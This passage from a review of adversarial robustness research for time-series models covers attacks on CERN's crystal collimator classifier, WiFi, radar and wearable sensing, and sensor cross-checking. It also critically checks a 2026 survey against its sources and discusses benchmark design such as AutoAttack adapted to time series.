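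A filter can also mask the gradient. WiFi sensing systems often remove outliers with a step that has no usable gradient. According to the survey by Kurniawan and colleagues, the attack WiAdv got around this by replacing the filter with a smooth approximation while computing the perturbation.

Padding can give an attacker an extra target. *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (2021) reports that perturbing only the padding, and not the frames that contain the gesture, could change the predictions of radar gesture recognisers. But if the system's own software fills the padding with zeros, an attacker at the antenna can't perturb it.

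### Aligning a crystal at CERN

*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* gives the best worked example, the crystal classifier at CERN. A motor rotates the crystal to find the angle at which it steers stray particles into an absorber, while two monitors record beam losses. At the right angle, losses usually fall near the crystal and rise sharply at the absorber. The network labels each window as "channeling" (aligned), "partial well" (a weaker effect that operators don't want) or "no channeling". Operators then look for the aligned region in the curve of probabilities over the whole scan.

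Fink and colleagues use attacks to search for the worst plausible noise and test whether it could mislead the classifier. Their threat model has no malicious attacker. Operators may stop the scan too early if the classifier reports alignment at a poor angle, or lose beam time repeating the scan if it misses the right one. Accuracy under attack doesn't predict how often these errors will happen, because real noise isn't optimized to mislead the network.

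Standard attack libraries can't handle this threat model directly, so Fink and colleagues put a small program, the wrapper, in front of the network:

1. The library chooses three numbers between −1 and 1 for each timestamp, one shared by both monitors and one for each monitor separately.
2. The wrapper scales these numbers to the noise budget described earlier (0.10 shared and 0.02 separate) and adds them to the recording.
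3. It normalises the altered window using its new mean and standard deviation.
4. It keeps the padding at zero and passes the result to the network.

Every step is differentiable, so the gradient runs back from the network's output to the numbers in step 1. The library can therefore treat the wrapper and network as one ordinary model with an L∞ budget of 1.

The shared number matters because alignment usually moves the two monitors in opposite directions. Under this budget, an attacker can lower one monitor and raise the other by at most 0.02 standard deviations each. With independent budgets of 0.12, the attacker could imitate or erase this opposite movement much more easily, which may be why accuracy was lower in that test.

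Many proof tools can't handle the variance, square root and division in the wrapper's normalisation step, so the study gives no proof of robustness and reports only the accuracy that remained under the attacks it tried.

The table shows this accuracy before and after Fink and colleagues fine-tuned the network on PGD examples:

| Budget, shared and separate | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
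|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| 0.20 and 0.04 | 39.2% | 57.8% |

At the chosen budget, fine-tuning made the network robust on about 20 more of the 296 test windows. Training and testing both used PGD, so another attack might find more errors. The printed definition of robust accuracy also counts a window as robust if the network's answer stays the same, even if that answer was wrong before the attack. Fink and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous alignment is still challenging.

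### Errors that last for several windows

Operators read the whole curve, so they may ignore an isolated wrong window. A run of wrong windows around the correct angle is more serious because it can hide the alignment.

Fink and colleagues tested this on one recording that contains all three classes. They computed a single perturbation to attack windows 190 to 205 together. The network's prediction changed from "channeling" to "partial well" in the attacked region, while the rest of the curve kept its shape.

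Errors like these are likely to persist from one window to the next, because neighbouring windows overlap almost entirely and the network averages over time, so moving the perturbation by one position should change little. But the demonstration used only one recording, and the attack needed to know later readings in advance, so it doesn't show how often plausible noise would produce such a run. To find out, a tester could attack many complete scans and report the longest run of wrong windows in each, and how often an operator would choose a different angle as a result.

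All of these perturbations were added to recorded data. Nobody disturbed a beam-loss monitor.

### What counts as a physical test

*RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) distinguishes digital attacks, which change a model's input data, from physical ones, which interfere with the sensing itself. Many experiments fall somewhere between the two, so it helps to ask which parts were real:

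| What is real | What success shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The network alone | The network has a weakness | Whether any recording could produce that input |
| The network and its preprocessing, with altered recordings | The weakness survives preprocessing | Whether anyone could cause the change at the sensor |
| The sensor and the interference, without the model | Someone can falsify readings | Whether they can do it precisely enough to fool the model |
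| Everything, running live | The attack works in that setting | Whether it works with other equipment or in other places |

### WiFi: limits in software and a test over the air

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, tried to make digital attacks more realistic. They smoothed the perturbation so that its values, like the radio measurements behind WiFi sensing, were related across neighbouring frequencies, moments and antennas. The table shows white-box success rates, averaged over five models and four budgets. The perturbation's L2 size ranged from 1% to 56% of the signal's.

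| Task and data set | Without physical limits | With physical limits |
|---|---|---|
| Activity, NTU-Fi (laboratory) | 53.5% | 27.1% |
| Activity, CSI-Bench (homes and offices) | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| Identity, CSI-Bench | 2.2% | 5.4% |

The first two rows suggest that much of the success of ordinary attacks depends on changes a radio channel is unlikely to produce. The last row suggests that the attack was weak, since removing limits should never make an attack less successful. The size of the drop in the first two rows is also uncertain, because the procedure as printed smooths the whole perturbation again after each step, which may weaken the attack more than physical realism requires.

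Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that tests with unconstrained attacks substantially overestimate the danger of attacks sent over the air, but they ran no over-the-air tests. They also assume that the attacker has compromised the device that runs the model, and malware on that device could ignore the limits of a radio channel unless the attacker wanted to avoid detection.

Kim and colleagues ran their attack both on recorded data and live between software-defined radios. As the perturbation grew, live success followed a similar pattern to offline success, but it was higher than offline at low strengths. They attribute the small differences to effects in the radio hardware. *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* (2024), by contrast, warns that perturbations are inevitably distorted as they travel through the air, which weakens attacks. The two can both be right, because Kim and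 colleagues' attacker controls the router that sends the signal, and they designed the perturbation around what that router can transmit. An attacker with a separate transmitter elsewhere in the room has less control over what arrives.

The live test used one set of equipment, with the attacker in one favourable position. Ordinary WiFi chips don't give users the access the attack needs, so Kim and colleagues expect manufacturers to build the attack in as a privacy feature.

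Average accuracy also hides differences between activities that matter for safety. On recorded data, a perturbation 3 decibels weaker than the signal reduced one classifier's accuracy almost to zero for falls, but much less for running. A perturbation used to protect people from being watched could therefore also disable an alarm for elderly people who fall.

### Radar: changing the measurement itself

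Physical attacks on radar often don't need a weakness in a neural network. In *Who is in Control?* (2020), researchers spoofed the radar on a real vehicle testbed, making it report obstacles that weren't there or put existing ones in the wrong place. They reported that their two defences detected the spoofing with very high accuracy.

If the radar reports an obstacle 20 metres ahead, a model that brakes is responding correctly to its input. Adversarial training can't stop the model from braking for a false obstacle without also teaching it to ignore real ones. The experiment therefore shows that attackers can falsify a radar's measurements, but it doesn't measure how robust a time-series classifier is to small perturbations.

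### Wearables: the missing experiment

Similarly, *Injected and Delivered* (2018) found that sound could disturb the motion sensors in 23 devices, and that an attacker could exert some control over 17 of them. The demonstrations included starting the motor of a self-balancing scooter and misleading a phone's navigation. These attacks had physical effects, but they targeted control and navigation systems, not classifiers of human activity.

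Attacks on activity classifiers, including the transfer tests by Sah and Ghasemzadeh, have used recorded data. The survey by Kurniawan and colleagues found no physically validated attack on wearable motion sensors. The missing experiment is to disturb a sensor while someone wears it and check whether the classifier outputs the activity the attacker chose. This is harder than either disturbing a sensor or fooling a classifier on recorded data, because the attacker has to produce a precise sequence of false readings while the wearer keeps moving.

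An attacker who has hacked the device doesn't need sound, since they can change the readings before the device sends them. *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors* (Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata, 2022) simulated this with recordings from devices on the chest, wrist and ankle. The attacker knew the classifier but could read and change only the ankle data. If the attacker also had good data on how the other sensors usually behave, the classifier reported the attacker's chosen activity more than half the time for every pair of true and chosen activities. With poorer data, the attack still worked well for some pairs but mostly failed for others.

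The ankle device was a good choice for the attacker because a classifier that used only its data recognised at least 88% of the examples of every activity. A classifier that used only the wrist device recognised just 53% of the walking examples, and one that used only the chest device recognised just 48% of the standing examples. Hacking the wrist or chest device might achieve less, but the study tested an attack only on the ankle device.

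### Checking sensors against each other

Tampering with one sensor can reveal the attack by making that sensor disagree with the others. Suppose two thermometers in a cold store have independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. The difference between their readings then has a standard deviation of about 0.14 °C, and an alarm set at three times that goes off when they differ by more than 0.42 °C. An attacker who controls one thermometer can shift its reading by roughly that much before the alarm becomes likely, while an attacker who controls both can shift them together by any amount without setting it off.

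The alarm doesn't show which thermometer is wrong. *Feature Shift Detection* (2021) makes the same point about any two sensors when nothing else is known about them. In its experiments with more than two sensors, compromising more of them made an attack slightly easier to detect but the affected sensors harder to identify.

Physical laws can take the place of a second sensor. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) uses the rule that people who leave one street have to appear somewhere else. With one compromised counter, this rule reduced the share of pedestrian-hours that an attacker could assign to the wrong place from 9.4% to 4.3%. With twenty compromised counters, it reduced the share only from 62.8% to about 51%, because an attacker who controls that many can invent a flow of people that nearly satisfies the rule.

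*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) studies attackers who disturb a water network and falsify readings to hide it. The detector is a neural network that has learned how the readings normally fit together. One of the three attacks, replay, substitutes readings from the same hour of an earlier day. The other two adjust the readings to fit together better, one with full knowledge of the detector and one with a model trained only on normal readings. The table shows recall, the share of disturbed timestamps that the detector flagged, so the attacker wants a low number.

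| Sensors under the attacker's control | Attack | Simulated network | Recordings from a real test plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All | Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All | Full knowledge | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All | Trained on normal readings | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Those on one controller | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Those on one controller | Full knowledge | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Those on one controller | Trained on normal readings | 0.34 | 0.36 |

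In the test plant, replaying one controller's readings hid almost none of the disturbance, because the replayed readings no longer matched the others. An attacker who knew the detector could use the same controller to hide most of it. Checking that sensors agree therefore protects well against crude tampering but much less well against an adaptive attack.

In the simulated network, replaying the readings of one controller cut the detector's recall from 0.60 to 0.36. With Erba and colleagues' best-case selections of sensors, partial replay raised recall until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 readings. Their summary that replay raises recall unless the attacker controls about 95% of the readings fits those selections, but it is too general because it doesn't fit the single-controller result.

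They also tested the attacks live in the plant. They caused five disturbances, and the detector caught four. It caught none when either of the two adjusted attacks was running. The water and the disturbances were real, but software simulated the tampering, and the attacker controlled all the sensors. The test shows that the attacks are fast enough for live use, but not that someone could break into the plant's network or that the attacks would work live with only some of the sensors.

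A system's protection depends less on how many sensors it has than on how many separate break-ins an attacker would need. If an attacker can take over a controller, ten sensors connected to it may offer no more protection than one.

### Real incidents

Attackers have falsified sensor readings outside the laboratory. Erba and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malware that changed the speed of nuclear centrifuges and sent false readings to hide this. This documented attack on a time series only had to make the plant look normal, and it isn't known as an adversarial attack on a learned model.

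The other attacks in this section were experiments by researchers, and none of the studies documents a hostile attack on a learned time-series model in everyday use. This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a successful attack may look like a faulty sensor or an ordinary wrong forecast, and a company that discovers one may not publish it. An owner who keeps only the model's outputs may be unable to investigate, because the altered readings are gone.

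The laboratory results also don't show that these attacks are common. Someone who can change the readings may find it easier to replay old data or switch the sensor off than to compute a perturbation. A security test should therefore include these simpler attacks, even if the model does well against PGD.

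## Using the surveys and benchmarks

Research on attacks against time-series models is scattered across medicine, wireless sensing, finance and industrial control, so many readers first learn of its results from a survey. Kurniawan and colleagues posted the broadest one, a systematic survey, in January 2026. It is useful for finding papers but unreliable about their contents, because several of its descriptions don't match the originals.

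### How the survey picked its papers

Kurniawan and colleagues searched five databases for work from 2019 to 2025 and found 847 records. They removed 156 duplicates, rejected 412 records on the title and abstract, and rejected another 152 after reading the full text. That left 127 papers:

- 42 on time-series classification and activity recognition
- 23 on reinforcement learning, where the attacker alters, for example, what an agent observes or the rewards it learns from
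- 18 on WiFi and radar sensing
- 15 on recognising actions from the positions of a person's joints
- 15 on defences
- 14 on medical and financial series

Forecasting and anomaly detection have no category of their own. Preprints on new topics also needed more than ten citations to be included, so the newest papers are more likely to be missing.

Two reviewers screened the titles and abstracts. Their agreement was 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is a good score, but it only measures agreement on which papers to keep, not the accuracy of the summaries. The selection is also hard to check, because the reference list must omit many of the 127 papers. It has 126 entries, of which 13 describe data sets and others are general surveys or papers from before 2019.

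### The four-part classification

Kurniawan and colleagues sort attacks by four properties:

1. *Target:* on-body sensors, contactless sensing, financial and industrial data, or agents that make a sequence of decisions.
2. *Method:* gradients, optimisation, generative models, search, changes to frequencies, or a network trained to produce perturbations.
3. *Temporal scope:* separate timestamps, whole stretches, a few critical moments, one pattern for every series, or changes whose effects carry over into later predictions.
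4. *Physical realism:* digital only, digital with physical limits, or demonstrated on hardware.

The scheme leaves out what the attacker knows at each moment and whether the target is a classifier or a forecaster. The last kind of temporal scope, called "causal", covers early changes that affect later predictions, but not attackers who can't see later readings. An attack computed with hindsight and one computed live can therefore get the same four labels. So can an attack on a classifier and one on a forecaster that read the same sensor, although the two attacks need different goals and scores. Anyone who uses the scheme should add both properties.

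### The realism score and the main figures

The survey rates papers from 1 to 3 on four qualities. Realism of the threat model has the lowest average, 1.7, while comparison with earlier methods averages 2.0, and rigour and reproducibility average 2.1 each. A paper scores 1 for realism if the attacker changes the model's input directly and without physical limits, 2 if the changes respect limits such as the sensor's range, and 3 if the researchers tested the attack on hardware.

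The 1.7 doesn't fit the survey's own counts. Kurniawan and colleagues list 89 studies as digital only, 21 as physically constrained, and 17 as tested in a laboratory or in the field. By their scoring rule, the average is

(89 × 1 + 21 × 2 + 17 × 3) / 127 = 1.43,

and the median is 1, not 2 as printed. Their conclusion that most threat models are unrealistic still holds, and on these counts it should be stronger.

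The survey's most prominent figure is the fall in accuracy from 95.1% to 3.4% in *Adar*, but it omits the caveat that the attacker altered precomputed features. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest at one point that such drops mean time-series classifiers are inherently more vulnerable than image classifiers. In their introduction, they more carefully describe the vulnerabilities as different but not necessarily greater.

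The survey also contrasts success rates of 85–98% for digital attacks with 70–97% for attacks tested on hardware. These ranges largely overlap, and they mix different kinds of success. The 97% measures how accurately an attack manipulated a radar's distance estimates, not how often a classifier gave a wrong label. The survey also states that white-box attacks succeed more than 85% of the time on every type of sensor, but in its own table the range for one activity data set starts at 80%.

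### Checking the survey against the originals

The table compares some of the survey's descriptions with the papers themselves. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks, one trained to generate realistic data and the other to distinguish it from real data.

| Description in the survey | What the original contains |
|---|---|
| Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked ResNet, FCN and InceptionTime | An attack on ResNet, and a test of whether the same altered series fooled FCN; nothing on InceptionTime |
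| They observed that perturbations are easier to see in series than in images | No such comparison; they call the noise in a plotted example imperceptible |
| Karim and colleagues introduced adversarial transformation networks, using GANs | An existing type of network that alters inputs, applied to a distilled model; no GAN |
| Pialla and colleagues kept perturbations smooth with Gaussian process priors | A penalty on jumps between neighbouring values |
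| People rated the changes of Belkhouja and colleagues' DTW attack as harder to notice | No test with people |

The idea of adversarial transformation networks goes back to a 2018 paper by Baluja and Fischer, which *GENADA* also cites.

Some of these errors do little harm. The claim that perturbations are easier to see in a curve than in a picture is attributed to the wrong source, but it is probably true, judging by Chen and colleagues' plots. The errors about methods are worse, because someone who rebuilt the smooth attack from the survey's description would build a different attack.

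The reference list has mistakes too. It lists *Learn from Adversarial Examples*, a paper by Xiao, Yang and colleagues on attacking forecasters, as an AAAI conference paper, but it appeared in a journal of Kaunas University of Technology. The list also gives the wrong co-authors for *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, although the survey's main text correctly includes TimeGPT, GPT-4, LLaMa and Mistral among the models attacked in that paper.

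The practical advice needs the same caution. Kurniawan and colleagues recommend avoiding Transformers for wearable activity recognition based on a single 2024 preprint. Their list of eight research gaps is a better starting point, but it is already dated. It lists certificates for DTW as a gap, and Liu, Alpcan and colleagues published such a certificate in May 2026, though with the errors described earlier.

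### Other reviews

Kalam and Poravi (2026) address a narrower question, whether methods that explain a model's output can help detect attacks on time series. They reviewed about 60 studies published up to June 2025 and concluded that SHAP, a popular method that assigns each input value a share of the output, is slow and can give unstable explanations when the data are noisy. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network, is faster but depends on the architecture. They also found few tests against subtle attacks that alter only part of a series. This gap is serious because an attacker may be able to reach only some of the readings.

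CySER's *Security of Time Series Machine Learning* (2025), a set of teaching slides from a workshop, covers noise, preprocessing, periodicity and outliers as challenges specific to time series. However, it introduces adversarial perturbations with a medical imaging example before turning to clinical time series.

The general surveys offer less on time series. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) cover twenty years of research, with 253 references, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They list vision, language, audio and the Internet of Things as their domains, and acknowledge that image classification and language processing largely shaped their categories. Neither their abstract nor their search terms include time series, so work on heart monitors would have to fit under medical AI or connected devices. Their advice to test with strong adaptive attacks, publish the settings, and compare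 models at equal budgets still applies to time series.

*Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), in the *International Journal of Computer Vision*, organises attacks by stage in a model's life cycle instead of by data type. It mainly argues that attacks at different stages are connected, and that isolated defences can't stop an attacker who combines these attacks. A forecasting model that its owner retrains on incoming readings is exposed to such combined attacks.

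### What RobustBench and AutoAttack provide for images

RobustBench makes results on images comparable by keeping most test conditions the same. Every model in a track is tested with the same perturbation budget, and the standard score comes from the same set of attacks, AutoAttack. Researchers can also download many of the models on the leaderboard. Tekeste and colleagues call RobustBench a milestone in standardising evaluation.

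AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of AutoPGD with different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the model's prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random patches using only the model's outputs. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The attacks set their own step sizes, which avoids the poorly chosen step sizes that probably weakened PGD in several of the time-series studies.

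Even this standard has limits. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) built a program that assembles a new attack for each defence from reusable parts. On 24 defences, it outperformed AutoAttack. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) warns that a defence that runs an optimisation on each input, for instance to clean it, can stop AutoAttack from working properly. The same could happen with a time-series model that cleans each window this way. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues note that researchers have paid little attention to how much each part of AutoAttack contributes, and test the parts separately.

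### Temporal AutoAttack

Kurniawan and colleagues propose a version of AutoAttack for time series, called T-AutoAttack. It keeps the four attacks but requires AutoPGD's changes to be smooth, uses DTW to limit FAB's changes, and confines Square Attack's changes to short stretches of the series. It also adds attacks for particular sensors, including one that keeps a phone's accelerometer and gyroscope readings consistent with each other.

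This design gives up an important advantage of AutoAttack. For images, all four attacks search the same set of permitted changes, so one can succeed where another fails. If only FAB searches the DTW set, a failure of FAB can't be distinguished from robustness to DTW changes. It would be better to run all the attacks under one limit, then repeat the test under the next.

Several technical problems also need solving before anyone can use it:

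- *Two classes.* One of AutoPGD's losses is −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃). Here z_y is the model's raw score for the correct class, z_other is the highest score among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. With two classes there is no third score, so the loss is undefined. The UCR data sets of hams, coffee beans and Italian electricity demand all have two classes.
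- *Range.* The standard AutoAttack program expects inputs between 0 and 1 and clips them to that range. In a z-normalised series, this would erase every reading below the mean. The tester has to rescale the data first, and the budget with it.
- *Length.* The proposal uses the same L2 budgets, up to 1.0, for all motion-sensor data. Spread evenly over one channel, a budget of 1.0 allows 0.18 per reading in a window of 30 readings but only 0.04 in a window of 512.

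There is no sign that anyone has built or run T-AutoAttack, and Kurniawan and colleagues provide no program for it. They report "preliminary" results for seven defences under adaptive attack, with accuracy drops of 6 to 23 percentage points, but describe no experiment, budget or attack settings. They give adversarial training 65% accuracy under a standard attack and 42% under an adaptive one, but the adaptive strategy they list for it includes a larger budget, which would lower accuracy even without adaptation. They likewise attack the certified defence beyond its certified radius. Although these figures appear in the survey's abstract, they are not a sound basis for ranking the defences.

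### Benchmarks for time series

The survey doesn't cite an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Time-Series Data* (Siddiqui, Dengel and Ahmed, 2020), which tested well-established image defences on time series. According to *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models through Adversarial Attack* (Galib and Bashyal, 2023), these included adversarial training; feature denoising, which filters the network's internal signals; and TRADES, which trains the network to give similar outputs for clean and altered inputs. Siddiqui and colleagues also examined how much accuracy on clean data a model loses when training makes its output smoother. They limited perturbations only by L∞, so their results don't cover shifts in time.

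Later benchmarks each cover one corner of the area. Kurniawan and colleagues describe two:

- RobustBenchHAR tests the recognition of actions from joint positions, with seven models, ten attacks, three data sets and two defended models.
- A benchmark for brain-computer interfaces compares nine defences on three network architectures and two EEG data sets.

For ordinary classifiers, *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) compares several defences on the UCR archive, using two classifiers and six white-box attacks. For forecasters, the closest equivalent is Zhang and colleagues' protocol, which specifies the attacker, how to construct the perturbation and how to score the results. It covers one variable at a time, and the unit of its budget is unclear and would have to be specified before others could reproduce its results.

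None of these is a time-series equivalent of RobustBench, the leaderboard for image robustness. A single leaderboard probably wouldn't work, because no one perturbation budget suits both ECGs and electricity loads. Separate tracks would be more realistic. One might cover heart rhythms in single-lead ECGs, with a fixed sampling rate, a budget in millivolts, a limit on how far beats can shift in time, and a set of publicly downloadable models. Agreeing on the budget is the hard part, because it requires cardiologists and people who know the device.

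### Reading a robustness claim

Until such tracks exist, readers have to check each claim themselves:

1. *Find the number in the original paper.* Surveys drop conditions, and the 3.4% above is a good example.
2. *Work out the largest change to one reading, in the sensor's units.* If the paper doesn't allow this, the claim can't be compared with any other.
3. *Ask who could make the change, and when.* Look for future readings in the attack's loss and for different changes to the same reading in overlapping windows.
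4. *Ask whether the correct answer is still the same.* This matters most when the label depends on timing or on a threshold.
5. *Compare the result with clean performance and with random noise of the same size.*
6. *Check that more steps and larger budgets do more damage.*
7. *For a defence, look for an attack designed against it, at the same budget as the standard attack.*
8. *See how the researchers split the data.* If windows from one recording overlap across the training and test sets, the model has already seen part of the test. The survey's proposed splits for motion sensors avoid this by putting each person in only one set.

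A paper that fails one of these checks may still be useful, for instance as a worst case.

### Is this a field of its own?

Siddiqui and colleagues argue against treating time series as a special case, calling adversarial examples "an inherent weakness of the model itself rather than the modality". The tools shared with image research support this view. Attackers of time-series models use FGSM and PGD, defenders use adversarial training and randomised smoothing, and DTW replaces one term in the same formulas. Even the certificate for DTW starts from an L2 guarantee. Image researchers had also already documented many of the mistakes in published time-series tests, such as masked gradients and missing adaptive attacks.

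Attacks on live speech face time limits, just as attacks on sensor data do. So do attacks on agents that act step by step, which is why Kurniawan and colleagues include reinforcement learning. If there is a natural category here, it may be all data that arrive in sequence.

The case for a separate field is that an expert in image attacks can run a technically sound test and still get the wrong answer. When the attack ignored preprocessing, the CERN classifier looked far weaker than it really was. Attacks on traffic forecasts lost most of their effect once each reading could have only one altered value. Neither problem comes up when testing a classifier on separate photographs, and forecasting also needs its own definition of success.

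New attacks also combine general methods with techniques specific to time series. *TSFAdv*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures how sensitive a forecaster is to changes in each frequency's strength and timing, then uses this to guide a general method for estimating gradients from queries. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues combine ordinary gradient attacks with a rule for choosing when to attack.

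On this evidence, time-series robustness is an application of general methods, but it needs its own threat models, units and tests. Treating it as a separate field would require stronger evidence, such as an attack or a proof that depends on the order of the data and has no counterpart in speech, video or reinforcement learning. For now, someone starting a project would do best to study attack methods in the image literature and ask the people who run the sensors what an attacker can change.
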